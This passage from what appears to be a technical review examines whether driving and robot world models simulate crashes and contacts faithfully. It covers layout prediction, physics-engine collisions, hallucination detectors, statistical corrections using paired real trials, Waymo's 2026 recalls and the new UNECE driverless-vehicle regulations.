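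The physics score barely reflects these differences, and it was slightly lower with the true paths than with the corrected ones. People preferred the full version in 55% and 57% of comparisons among the three, but each set of comparisons used only five scenes, and people were judging which video looked best.

Even with the true paths, three older generators trained mostly on ordinary driving had physics scores of only 0.38 to 0.58 on the first set, compared with 0.69 for PhyGenesis. DiST-4D scored lowest, although it was the only one of the three that also received a depth map of the first frame. The models differ in other ways, but the depth map evidently did not enable DiST-4D to generate realistic collisions.

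Zhou and colleagues do not report how often CARLA paths that end in a collision still do so after correction. If the corrector turned some collisions into near misses, those crashes would be lost before the video model ran.

### Predicting the layout

Other models predict the layout themselves. GenieDrive, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), predicts occupancy, a 3D grid that records which parts of space are filled, and by what. It predicts each new grid from the previous ones and the driving command, then projects the grids into the camera views as maps of labelled regions. A video model turns these maps into footage. *ORV* (2025) also uses occupancy to generate robot videos, but takes the grids as input instead of predicting them.

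Because all the cameras share one grid, a truck has the same location in every map. A cell holds only one label, so a car and a wall cannot fill the same cell. But the cells have no mass, and the grid does not stop a truck from shrinking or disappearing at the next step.

GenieDrive's forecasts lose accuracy quickly. The overlap between predicted and true cells, averaged over types of object, was 50% after one second, 36% after three and 24% after six. Compressing and restoring a known grid gave an overlap of 86%, so most of the error comes from prediction. The grids are half a second apart, in which time a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres, so a brief contact could fall between two grids.

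In one scene, three models received a command to turn right. Vista's car stood still, Epona's drove straight and GenieDrive's turned. This is a good illustration of GenieDrive's better control, but it does not show that occupancy was the cause, because the tests removed other parts of the model and never the occupancy stage. Over 20 seconds, GenieDrive's FVD was 137, worse than the 95 for MagicDrive-V2, which received boxes and maps as input.

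*BirdDreams*, a November 2026 paper by Seo, Seo and colleagues, uses a simpler layout. The model generates the camera video together with a schematic top-view video of the same scene that shows vehicles as plain boxes. Vehicles rarely hide each other in this view, and one pixel always covers about 14 centimetres. Two networks, one for each video, exchange information throughout denoising. To apply an action, the system shifts and rotates the latest top view as if only the ego vehicle had moved, and the model then predicts how everyone else moves.

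BirdDreams needs only one camera image to start. It predicts the paths of other vehicles, which OmniDreams normally receives as external input, so those vehicles can react when the ego vehicle does something new.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained versions of OmniDreams that had to predict the other vehicles from camera video alone. When the ego vehicle was given a path to follow, BirdDreams reduced its average distance from that path: from 5.9 to 3.8 metres on one dataset and from 5.4 to 3.4 metres on nuScenes. The remaining distance is about the width of a lane, though part of it may come from errors in estimating the path from video.

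Twenty-five people then compared pairs of videos in which the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. Both models received the same road map. Across 375 comparisons, viewers found the other vehicles more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in OmniDreams 24% of the time. They reported impossible motion, such as vehicles teleporting or passing through objects, in OmniDreams in 27% of comparisons and in BirdDreams in 9%. But viewers could report faults only in the video they had rejected, so the fault figures exclude faults in the preferred videos and probably exaggerate the difference between the models.

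This comparison is better evidence for explicit structure than GenieDrive's, because the two models share origins. However, it does not isolate the effect of the top view, because BirdDreams is also much larger than the other model. Its second network began as a copy of the first.

Given the same start and ego path, BirdDreams generated a video of a crash with one random seed and a video with a safe outcome with another. This variety is desirable, but Seo and colleagues did not test whether crashes occur at a realistic rate.

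### Keeping a persistent 3D scene

*Neural Voxel Dynamics* (Wang and Mitra, 2026) stores the scene in a 3D grid that carries over from step to step. It takes features from V-JEPA, the video network discussed earlier, and uses estimated depth to place them in the grid. It marks each cell as empty, occupied or hidden behind something. A learned model predicts which way each cell's contents will move and moves the features with them. Hidden cells stay in the grid, so an object can persist while temporarily out of sight.

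The paper tests the effect of the third dimension by comparing its model with a second one of similar size, trained with the same method and objective, that predicts 2D image features instead.

| Material | Error of the flat model | Error of the 3D model |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Fluids | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Smoke | 1.62 | 1.00 |

The errors measure distance from the true features in the 3D grid. The benefit was large for fluids and smoke but small for rigid bodies, where the two models' results overlapped considerably. With true instead of estimated depth, the rigid-body error fell to 0.19, so poor depth estimates limit the method's accuracy.

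On simulated scenes from a dataset it had not trained on, the 3D model's motion error was 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the flat model. The error is relative to the true motion, so predicting no motion would score 1. Both models were therefore only slightly better than that on this measure, although the 3D model predicted directions more accurately.

Accuracy also declines beyond about three seconds as noise builds up in the grid. On a sample of the five-second Physics-IQ experiments, guiding a video generator with the predicted motion raised its score only from 0.389 to 0.391. Wang and Mitra developed the method for a fixed camera and note that it scales poorly to moving cameras and large outdoor spaces. The method is a promising way to represent objects, but it is far from supporting a 20-second driving test.

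In other persistent scenes, a physics engine computes the motion. *SimFoundry* (2026) turns a video of a robot's surroundings into separate 3D objects for a simulator. *Real2Sim* (2026) rebuilds street scenes from Gaussian splats, small coloured blobs that together look like the original footage, and simulates collisions between the vehicles.

### A braking collision in a physics engine

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a wet road. It starts to brake 18 metres behind a stationary 3,000-kilogram van. A simple engine would proceed as follows:

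1. It calculates the braking. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, the car slows at μg, or 4.9 metres per second squared. When it reaches the van, its speed is √(15² − 2 × 4.9 × 18), or 7.0 metres per second.
2. It moves the car forward in small time steps and checks whether the outlines of the two vehicles touch.
3. At contact, it applies an equal and opposite push to each vehicle. The size of this push, the impulse, is

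J = (1 + e)v / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here v is the closing speed, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and e is the restitution, the ratio of the vehicles' separation speed to their closing speed. With e = 0.1, J is about 7,700 newton-seconds. The car slows to 1.9 metres per second, and the van starts moving at 2.6 metres per second.

4. Friction slows both vehicles. If their brakes are on, the van slides about 70 centimetres.
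5. The engine draws the motion as a plain guide video, and a video model turns this into realistic footage.

*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) includes a small simulator that handles contact in this way. It takes masses, speeds, shapes and restitution as input and produces a five-second guide for the video model Wan 2.1-VACE.

The result depends on quantities that a camera cannot measure directly. If the engineer sets the friction coefficient to 0.7, the car stops after 16.4 metres and avoids the crash, although every frame still obeys the laws of motion. An error in the van's mass would matter less here because it affects only what happens after the impact. A van of 2,000 kilograms would move off at 3.3 metres per second instead of 2.6.

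Rigid bodies also do not crumple, break or shed parts. The coefficient of restitution accounts for the speed lost in the crash but not for the damage, so the video model has to add dents and broken glass itself or leave the cars undamaged. A policy driving behind them would then never have to avoid a loose bumper. An engine can simulate deformation if it is given the materials' properties. *Real2Sim* made its vehicles softer than real ones to emphasise the effect, and the damage looks exaggerated at moderate speeds.

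Models trained on simulated rigid-body crashes may reproduce the simulator's omissions. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) combines about 25,000 such crashes from CARLA with 12,000 clips of real crashes, so researchers could use it to check for this.

Finally, a physics engine can't predict people's decisions. It can calculate how far the car travels once its brakes are on, but not whether the van's driver looks in the mirror and pulls away. Simulating the driver's decision still requires a model of behaviour, and it is hard to estimate how often people do dangerous things.

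### When the video departs from the simulation

Even a correct simulation is of little use if the video doesn't match it. Liao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation*, tested this with a robot system called SimPWM. The physics engine MuJoCo positions the robot arm, while simple written rules determine when the gripper holds an object, how the object moves with it and where it falls. The system represents objects as 3D points taken from the first image. It renders the simulated scene as a rough video, which a fine-tuned video model then makes realistic.

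The researchers chose 133 recordings in which a real robot lifted something. They replayed the arm's movements but froze the simulated objects, so nothing should have left the table. They also ran a version in which the gripper never closed. A VLM judge, blind to which system had made each video, decided whether the object rose. It agreed with a human in 44 of 46 randomly sampled cases. The results table covers the 96 rigid objects and two video models trained on the same 845 recordings.

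| Video model | Lifts in the normal simulation | Lifts with an open gripper | Lifts with frozen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 42% | 11% | 10% |
| LTX-2.3 | 57% | 39% | 49% |

LTX-2.3 mostly ignored the simulated objects and inferred the lift from the arm's movement. Because the arm and the object nearly always rise together in the training recordings, a model can learn to follow either one. Liao and colleagues suspect that MiniMax-H3 follows the objects because its original training had already taught it to copy a reference video.

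Mismatched simulation data weakened this tendency. When MiniMax-H3 trained on all 3,000 recordings, including the roughly one quarter in which the grasp did not match the simulator's, freezing the objects removed only 43% of its lifts. After training on only the consistent recordings, freezing them removed 75%.

With LTX-2.3, even a flawless simulator could therefore produce many false successes. A tester could take the result from the simulator's record instead of the video, but in closed-loop testing the false lift would still mislead the policy. A similar check for driving would keep the ego vehicle's path but move the van out of the way. If the video still showed a crash, the model's output would not be following the simulated van's position.

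In a separate test, the researchers compared a rough video of the robot alone with one that also showed the simulated objects. Adding the objects cut missed pick-ups from 54% to 38%, but more than half of the additional pick-ups were of the wrong object. The arm's accuracy did not change.

SimPWM's simulator also makes mistakes. Its grasp matched the real one in 69.5% of the recordings where the researchers could tell whether the two matched. It does not model pushing, pouring or folding. The tests also replayed recorded actions, so no policy had to respond to the video.

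### Whether explicit structure is necessary

Yang and colleagues, who built GenieDrive, argue that a network that turns commands directly into video will copy the biases of its training data. Cars in public driving footage mostly go straight, so a model may show the car going straight even when the command is to turn. Liao and colleagues add that researchers can alter a simulated state and check whether the video changes to match, which is impossible if the model has no such state.

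The main objections to adding these components are that they can limit the variety of scenes and that preparing scenes for an engine takes work. Mei and colleagues emphasise the second. Systems like *SimFoundry* automate much of this work, but someone still has to choose what to simulate. Wang and Mitra object that hybrid systems must select a material model in advance and estimate its parameters. SimPWM simulates only the objects in its first image. A driving layout with boxes for cars and pedestrians may have no way to represent a mattress on the road, though a model trained on broad video could generate one.

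Supporters of learned physics can also cite RoboWorld, in which Jeon and colleagues ranked robot policies almost perfectly without a physics engine. *PhysRVG* rewards correct motion during training, so it needs no engine during generation. But results vary between tasks. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), a learned simulator for surgical robots, simulated and real success rates correlated at only 0.696, and quality fell when thin structures touched.

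Of the kinds of explicit structure, geometry has the clearest support from ablations. Liao and colleagues compared two models from the same family, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. One model received the robot's commands as numbers, and the other received a rough video of the simulated scene. The overlap between the generated and real arm was 0.40 with the numbers and 0.75 with the video. The separate test with the robot alone suggests that nearly all of this improvement comes from the drawing of the arm.

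For contact, the gains are smaller and depend on the task. When SimPWM used a learned model of point motion instead of its written rules, it missed 46% of pick-ups, up from 38%. Its videos matched the shapes of held cloth and rope slightly better, but only 24 recordings tested this. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) develops this compromise, using a learned model to move the points and a video model to draw them.

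A physics engine also records every simulated contact, which makes it the better choice for a crash test when the vehicles' paths and the road conditions are known. These studies don't show whether hybrids predict real crashes better than learned models do, because none of them measured collision recall or false collision rates against real crashes. Researchers could measure both by running the same video model, with and without an engine, from the moments before recorded crashes and near misses.

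## Detecting unreliable rollouts and checking them against real trials

A closed-loop test usually has no recording showing how a rollout should have ended. A tester who doubts a rollout can check the world model for signs of error, or run some of the same trials in the real world and compare the results.

### Warning signals inside the model

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that world models hallucinate mainly where they have little training data. To test this, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 runs (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. The runs mix expert, random, deliberately disturbed and human control, and every task has a live simulator that can supply the correct outcome. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks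 and held back the other 10.

They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- Perceptual: the encoder and decoder change the picture before the model predicts anything. An unfamiliar maze, for example, comes back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- Action-marginalized: the video looks plausible but hardly depends on the action.
- Scene-diverging: the rollout reaches an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

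They also propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- Round-trip error. If ẑ is the predicted latent for the next frame, this is ‖ẑ − encode(decode(ẑ))‖. It is large when the decoded frame contains something that the encoder cannot represent well.
- Denoising instability. This measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame shifts during the later denoising steps.
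- Variation between seeds. The model generates the next frame several times from different random noise, and the signal measures how much the results differ.

All three signals rise with the amount of motion, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. They defined quality as how much closer the rollout was to the true frames than the last real frame, repeated.

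The table shows how well the signals identified two faults. A model "ignores the action" if swapping in actions from other runs raises its prediction error by no more than 10%. Each value is the probability that a faulty case gets a higher warning score than a sound one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | Ignores the action | No better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
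| Denoising instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The signals clearly help detect ignored actions. For the second fault, denoising instability and variation between seeds are only barely better than a simple measure of motion, and round-trip error is slightly worse. Hansen and Wang also aggregated these results by task, so the table is better evidence of which tasks the model handles badly than of which individual rollouts are wrong.

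### Filling gaps in the data

If hallucinations come from a lack of training data, training more on the tasks with little data should reduce them. In MMBench2, the 20 tasks with the most footage supply 26% of the frames, while the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with equal sampling from every task, which they call coverage-aware sampling. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, equivalent to about an 18% cut in squared pixel error, and all three warning signals fell.

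For each of the 10 unseen tasks, 50 new runs were collected. In one version, the world model generated rollouts for several action sequences, and the simulator carried out the sequence with the highest round-trip error. After the model was fine-tuned, a planner used it to choose actions, and the results were scored from 0 to 1.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
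| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by round-trip error | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Much of the recovery came from retraining the encoder and decoder, which had reproduced the unseen tasks very badly. The encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, a general video model, reproduced those tasks well without retraining, so large video models may be less prone to perceptual hallucination.

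Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of the scene. The method of collecting data is also hard to transfer to driving, because the actions whose outcomes the model predicts worst are safe to try in a simulator but might cause crashes on a road.

### Detectors that learn from observed outcomes

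Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to recognise unreliable robot video. They feed recorded actions from successful and failed attempts into a world model and compare each eight-frame stretch with what the camera recorded. Three measures capture agreement in image features (q₁), depth (q₂) and motion (q₃), and a fourth rates image quality (q₄). After scaling each from 0 to 1, they calculate

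hallucination score = 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4

The network learns to predict this score from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image, so it can score a rollout that has no matching recording.

People labelled 50 stretches and marked 18 as hallucinated. The detector gave a hallucinated stretch a higher score than a sound one 94% of the time (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). Scoring the stretches by low image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, so the hallucinated stretches tended to have better image quality than the sound ones.

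Chen and colleagues used the detector to train policies. They multiplied the reward for each stretch by 1 − αH, where H is the predicted hallucination score and α sets the strength of the penalty. On three groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator, training raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7% with the detector and to 60.9% without it. The detector raised success by 8.0 percentage points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 points on the third until the researchers increased α. On a real G1 robot, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a policy trained with WoVR and 27 for the original. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The study did not test whether the detector makes simulated success rates more accurate.

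A detector can also show which parts of a picture are unreliable. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the probability q that the error in each small part of the latents is below a threshold. One version of the training penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability, so overconfidence increases it.

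The method highlighted a carrot that appeared from nowhere in a gripper and areas hidden behind the robot's arm. But the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.37 with a fixed threshold and −0.17 with an adjustable one. The theoretical guarantee holds only for situations like those in the training data, but safety tests often have to go beyond those situations.

### Comparing the video with the commands

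Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, use a single network that predicts video from a robot's actions and can also recover the actions from video. After each chunk of l frames, the system calculates

disagreement = (1/l) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖

where a is the commanded action and â is the action recovered from the generated frames. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops.

Tseng and colleagues ran seven table-clearing policies on a real robot and in the world model, starting each policy from the same 36 or 37 positions in both. Stopping doubtful rollouts raised the Pearson correlation with real success rates from 0.871 to 0.929 and cut the ranking error (MMRV) from 0.151 to 0.119. This is the most direct evidence that a warning signal can improve a policy test, although it comes from one workspace. They describe the disagreement as an indicator of reliability, not a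 calibrated probability of error.

A similar check for driving should catch the van scene, where GEM stopped the ego vehicle even though its path led into a collision. It would miss the rear-end case where the car ahead accelerates away, because the ego vehicle may still follow its commands perfectly.

### Smooth rollouts with a wrong safe ending

A rollout that smoothly replaces a crash with ordinary driving could pass all three of Hansen and Wang's checks. The encoder handles ordinary driving well, so the round-trip error should be low. If the model has learned that such encounters always end safely, its estimate should settle quickly during denoising, and different seeds should give similar results.

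Using variation between seeds as a warning signal could even make the worse model look more reliable. If an encounter has a 50% chance of ending in a crash in reality, an accurate model generates a crash with about half of its seeds. This variation produces a high warning signal, while a model that never generates a crash produces a lower one.

The moments before a crash are rare in the training data, so under Hansen and Wang's theory they might raise the signals whatever ending the model generates. HaWMPO's detector has the further advantage of learning from failed attempts and receiving the robot's actions, so it could learn that an object should not rise after a missed grasp. Li and colleagues saw this kind of false success most clearly in policies that often failed. But the detector scores whole frames, so a small gap between gripper and object may have little effect on the score.

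None of these studies tested whether a detector can flag rollouts that leave out a crash. Researchers could test this with the 100 recorded accident scenes for which Vista and GEM mostly generated safe endings. A useful detector would give those false safe endings higher warning scores than it gives correct predictions of safe encounters.

### Why discarding doubtful rollouts can bias a test

Crashes involve abrupt motion and rare situations, so a detector may flag them as unreliable more often than safe driving. Suppose a policy crashes in 40 of 1,000 rollouts, and the detector flags 200 rollouts, including 25 of the crashes. If the tester discards everything flagged, 15 crashes remain in 800 rollouts, and the measured crash rate falls from 4.0% to 1.9% even though the policy has not changed.

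The alternative is to keep the flagged rollouts in the total and treat their endings as unknown. The crash rate then lies between 1.5% (15/1,000), if none of them should have ended in a crash, and 21.5% (215/1,000), if all of them should have. These bounds are valid only if the unflagged rollouts are correct, and some may not be if the detector misses wrong endings that look smooth and safe.

Such a wide range is of little use, but a tester can narrow it by checking a random sample of the flagged cases on a test track or in a trusted physics simulator. If 10 of 50 sampled cases end in a crash, the 95% confidence interval for all flagged cases is about 10% to 34%. The overall crash rate is then between about 3.5% and 8.2%. The tester could draw the sample from the ledger of exclusions proposed in *WM-Cov*.

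Stopping rollouts early can also bias the results. If a robot rollout stops before the robot puts the object down, it shows no success and will tend to lower the success rate. Counting a driving rollout as safe because it stopped before any crash would make the policy look safer.

### Correcting simulated rates with paired real trials

Paired trials can correct a simulator's average error without identifying which rollouts are wrong. Let Y be 1 if a real trial fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let S be the result of the matching simulated trial. With n pairs and N further simulated trials,

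corrected failure rate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between reality and simulation. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average, even with a poor simulator, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the conditions under test.

Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 real trials, while the world model shows failures in 30 of the matching rollouts. The model misses 14 of the real failures and shows 4 that didn't happen. In 10,000 further rollouts, the failure rate is 28%. Adding the 10-point gap between the real trials and their matching rollouts gives a corrected rate of 38%, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The real trials alone give 40%, with a standard error of 4.9 points, and it would take about 140 real trials to match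 the precision of the corrected estimate.

The closely related method of control variates multiplies every S by a constant β, which reduces the simulator's influence when it is a poor guide. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)) · Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the robot example the best β is about 0.66, which makes the 100 pairs worth about 160 real trials.

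Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested prediction-powered inference on a real robot arm paired with a physics simulator. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, the method saved more than 25% of the real trials when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and more than 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was about −0.05, it saved none. Adding simulated trials narrows the confidence interval only until most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, the correction for simulator error estimated from the pairs. They also warn that when there are few pairs, the usual confidence intervals for control variates can miss the true value more often than they should.

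Work from 2026 extends both methods. *Beyond Binary Success* applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones with Gaussian splats. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* corrects a policy's value estimates during training. The method resets a simulator to each state in the real data, repeats the recorded action and compares the results. A video model cannot be reset this exactly because an image does not determine every speed and force. The matched trials by Tseng and colleagues could supply pairs for a video model, but their study reports correlations and rankings, not corrected success rates.

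### Why few real crashes limit the correction

Suppose a driving policy crashes in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the world model reproduces 10% of those crashes and invents none. Its simulated crash rate is 0.01%. A tester then pairs 1,000 real encounters with simulated ones. The pairs have a 41% chance of including no crash that the model missed. The rectifier (the average difference between real and simulated results) is then zero, and the estimate stays at a tenth of the true rate. One missed crash would raise the estimate to 0.11%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether such a crash happens to occur during the test.

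More simulation does not solve this. When crashes are rare and the model produces no false collisions, ρ² is roughly equal to the collision recall, so a recall of 0.10 can reduce the variance by only about 10%. False collisions weaken the correction further. The NWM, the driving model trained on accident videos, had a recall of 86% half a second before impact and a false collision rate of at most 1% on nuScenes clips. If the true crash rate is 0.1% and the false collision rate is exactly 1%, ρ² is only about 0.07, and even unlimited simulation would reduce the number of real encounters needed by about 7%. With a false collision rate of 0.1%, the reduction would be about 40%.

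The correction works much better for quantities that can be measured on every drive. Luo and colleagues paired real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives and measured the closest distance to another vehicle in each. With 138 pairs and 781 further simulated drives, their estimate of the average closest distance was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The paired measurements had a correlation of 0.995, far higher than a tester could expect for crashes. The average is also a poor guide to rare collisions, and Luo and colleagues list such extreme risks as future work.

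The rectifier also applies only to the policy that produced the pairs. After an update, the policy may reach situations where the simulator makes different errors, so engineers need new real trials before relying on the correction.

### How a planner responds to real and generated video

Another check uses every scene, not just dangerous ones. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, showed a driving planner real and generated video of the same scene. The video model received the recorded road map, ego motion, weather, time of day and bounding boxes for the other agents. If the generated video is a good substitute, the planner should respond to both in the same way.

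The planner's output is partly random, so the researchers drew 10 planned paths from each of the two videos. They measured the distance from each path to the nearest path in the other video's set and averaged the results. They then shuffled the 20 paths between the two sets 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger average distance than the original sets, they concluded that the planner had responded differently to the two videos.

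| Generated video | Scenes with no detected difference | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real video | 69.6% | 39.9 |
| Without boxes for other agents | 55.3% | 39.0 |
| Changed to rain | 69.3% | 151.3 |
| Changed to night | 67.7% | 493.4 |

A perfect video model would reach about 95%, because the test wrongly detects a difference in 5% of cases. The planner therefore responded differently in at least a quarter of the scenes even under matching conditions. With only 10 paths per video, the test could also have missed smaller differences. Removing the boxes changed the other cars' positions and the planner's response, but the FVD improved slightly. The planner's response is therefore a more useful measure than FVD for choosing a simulator.

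The clips had only 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels, and the planner never acted on its plans. The recorded boxes gave the video model the other agents' positions, so it did not have to predict whether a car would pull out. Wang and colleagues note that the test does not assess physical realism or road safety. The test is best suited to systems such as OmniDreams, which also receive the agents' positions from outside.

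## Evidence from deployed systems and what regulators require

Companies that run driverless cars are best placed to find out whether a world model simulates crashes accurately, because they have both the simulator and a long record of real driving. So far they have published demonstrations and operating totals, but almost nothing on how accurate their simulators are.

### What developers have disclosed

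When Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. The model generates lidar data as well as video, so a test can exercise both kinds of sensor. It can also turn a dashcam clip into camera and lidar data, which Waymo considers the most factual way to use the model because it starts from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't record distances or anything outside its view, so the model has to generate both.

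Waymo acknowledges that longer scenes are harder to compute and to keep stable, so it made a more efficient version of the model. Its clips of simulated drives around a stopped vehicle on a freeway and past motorcyclists on a steep street show that long runs are possible. Waymo has not published how long such runs stay accurate or how often agents vanish in them.

Google DeepMind has been more open about the limits of Genie 3, on which Waymo's model is built. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model supports a few minutes of interaction, its visual memory reaches back about a minute, and inaccuracies tend to accumulate. It cannot reproduce real places exactly, and text is often legible only if the prompt supplies it. They also describe interaction between several independent agents as an open research problem, which is a serious limit for simulating traffic. They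 reported these limits in August 2025 for the general model. Waymo's scene controls may get around some of them, but Waymo has not reported which ones remain.

Wayve makes the most direct claim about road results. Autonomous Vehicle International reports the company's statement that, in early studies, tests in GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, closely mirrored real driving. A close match in ordinary driving would not show that simulated crashes match real ones. Wayve also reports a fivefold fall in the share of synthetic tests it rejects, which could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether models such as GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluations, in DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the UK government. The project suggests that Wayve considers the question open.

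Baidu launched Apollo World on 3 November 2026. *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界*, from the Chinese business outlet 创业最前线 (2026), describes it as a virtual city where AI agents control the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A robotaxi can complete a whole trip there, from accepting the order to dropping off the passenger. Baidu's criteria for a good world model include physical accuracy and persistence, meaning that objects must not vanish and details must not drift. The launch coverage gives no scores for these criteria.

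Apollo World reportedly covers 100,000 virtual kilometres a day. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Baidu drives more than 700,000 kilometres on real roads, with a safety operator on board and no dangerous situation, before it releases a new version of its driving software. Apollo World would need about a week to cover that distance. Driving 700,000 kilometres without a dangerous situation only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about one dangerous situation per 234,000 kilometres. Virtual kilometres could extend the evidence to rarer events, but only if those events happen in Apollo World about as often as they do on the road.

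### Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones

Waymo recalled its driverless systems twice in the spring of 2026. It filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
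|---|---|---|
| Systems recalled | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Dated events in the filing | 1 on 20 April | 1 on 11 April, 5 on 19 April, 7 on 18 May |
| What the cars did | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Drove past closure signs or between cones |
| Decision to recall | 24 April | 8 June |
| Response | Immediate limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at the time of filing | Limits on freeway driving, then new software on all driverless vehicles by 29 June |

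The totals include every system with the fault, whether or not it failed. The only flood event in the filing involved an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and injured no one.

The construction-zone events had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that closed ramps leading to planned roadworks. A month later, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Simulator tests that checked only whether a car could read a closure sign would have missed the problem with how the cars prioritised hazards.

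Floods and roadworks are familiar hazards, and Waymo's February demonstrations included a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The recalls show that a company can know about a type of hazard and be able to generate it in simulation, yet still encounter a dangerous version of it on the road. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but made the wrong decision. To test that decision, a simulator has to predict what the water would do to the car as well as how it would look. The depth of floodwater often can't be seen from the surface, and a model that let the car drive through unharmed would make the wrong decision look safe.

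None of this shows that Waymo's world model missed or caused the failures. Waymo doesn't mention simulation in either filing, and it left the separate field for the cause blank in both. Engineers may never have simulated such a road, may have simulated it and judged slowing down to be enough, may have seen a safe outcome in the simulator, or may have found the problem there before a fix was ready. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, from the Chinese outlet 具身研习社 (2026), also warns against blaming the world model and argues that companies should turn each real failure into a set of simulated variations.

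Waymo could use the same events to test the simulator by running the old software in the world model from a few seconds before each of the 13 construction-zone entries and counting how many the model reproduces. If it reproduced all 13 and the events were independent, its recall for such failures would be at least 79% with 95% confidence. Because 12 of the 13 happened on just two days, the evidence would be weaker than that, but still more than any of these companies has published.

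### What regulators ask of simulation

The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted its first two rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 extends similar requirements to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

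Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within the six months allowed by the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month for the new framework to take effect.

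Under both rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, monitoring after release, and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

Simulation can supply part of that evidence if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, summarises what the draft global regulation requires of a manufacturer:

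- describe what the simulation software covers, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable;
- document the sources of uncertainty and estimate the numerical error;
- compare simulated results with real ones and explain any differences.

The draft requires the quality of the simulation to be in proportion to the risk, but sets no minimum accuracy. An approval authority can run its own confirmatory tests in simulation, and under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests should stay within what the software can handle. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a provision under which assessors judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations. London's employer and Foretellix both sell simulation or testing tools, so they have an interest in presenting the rules as demanding.

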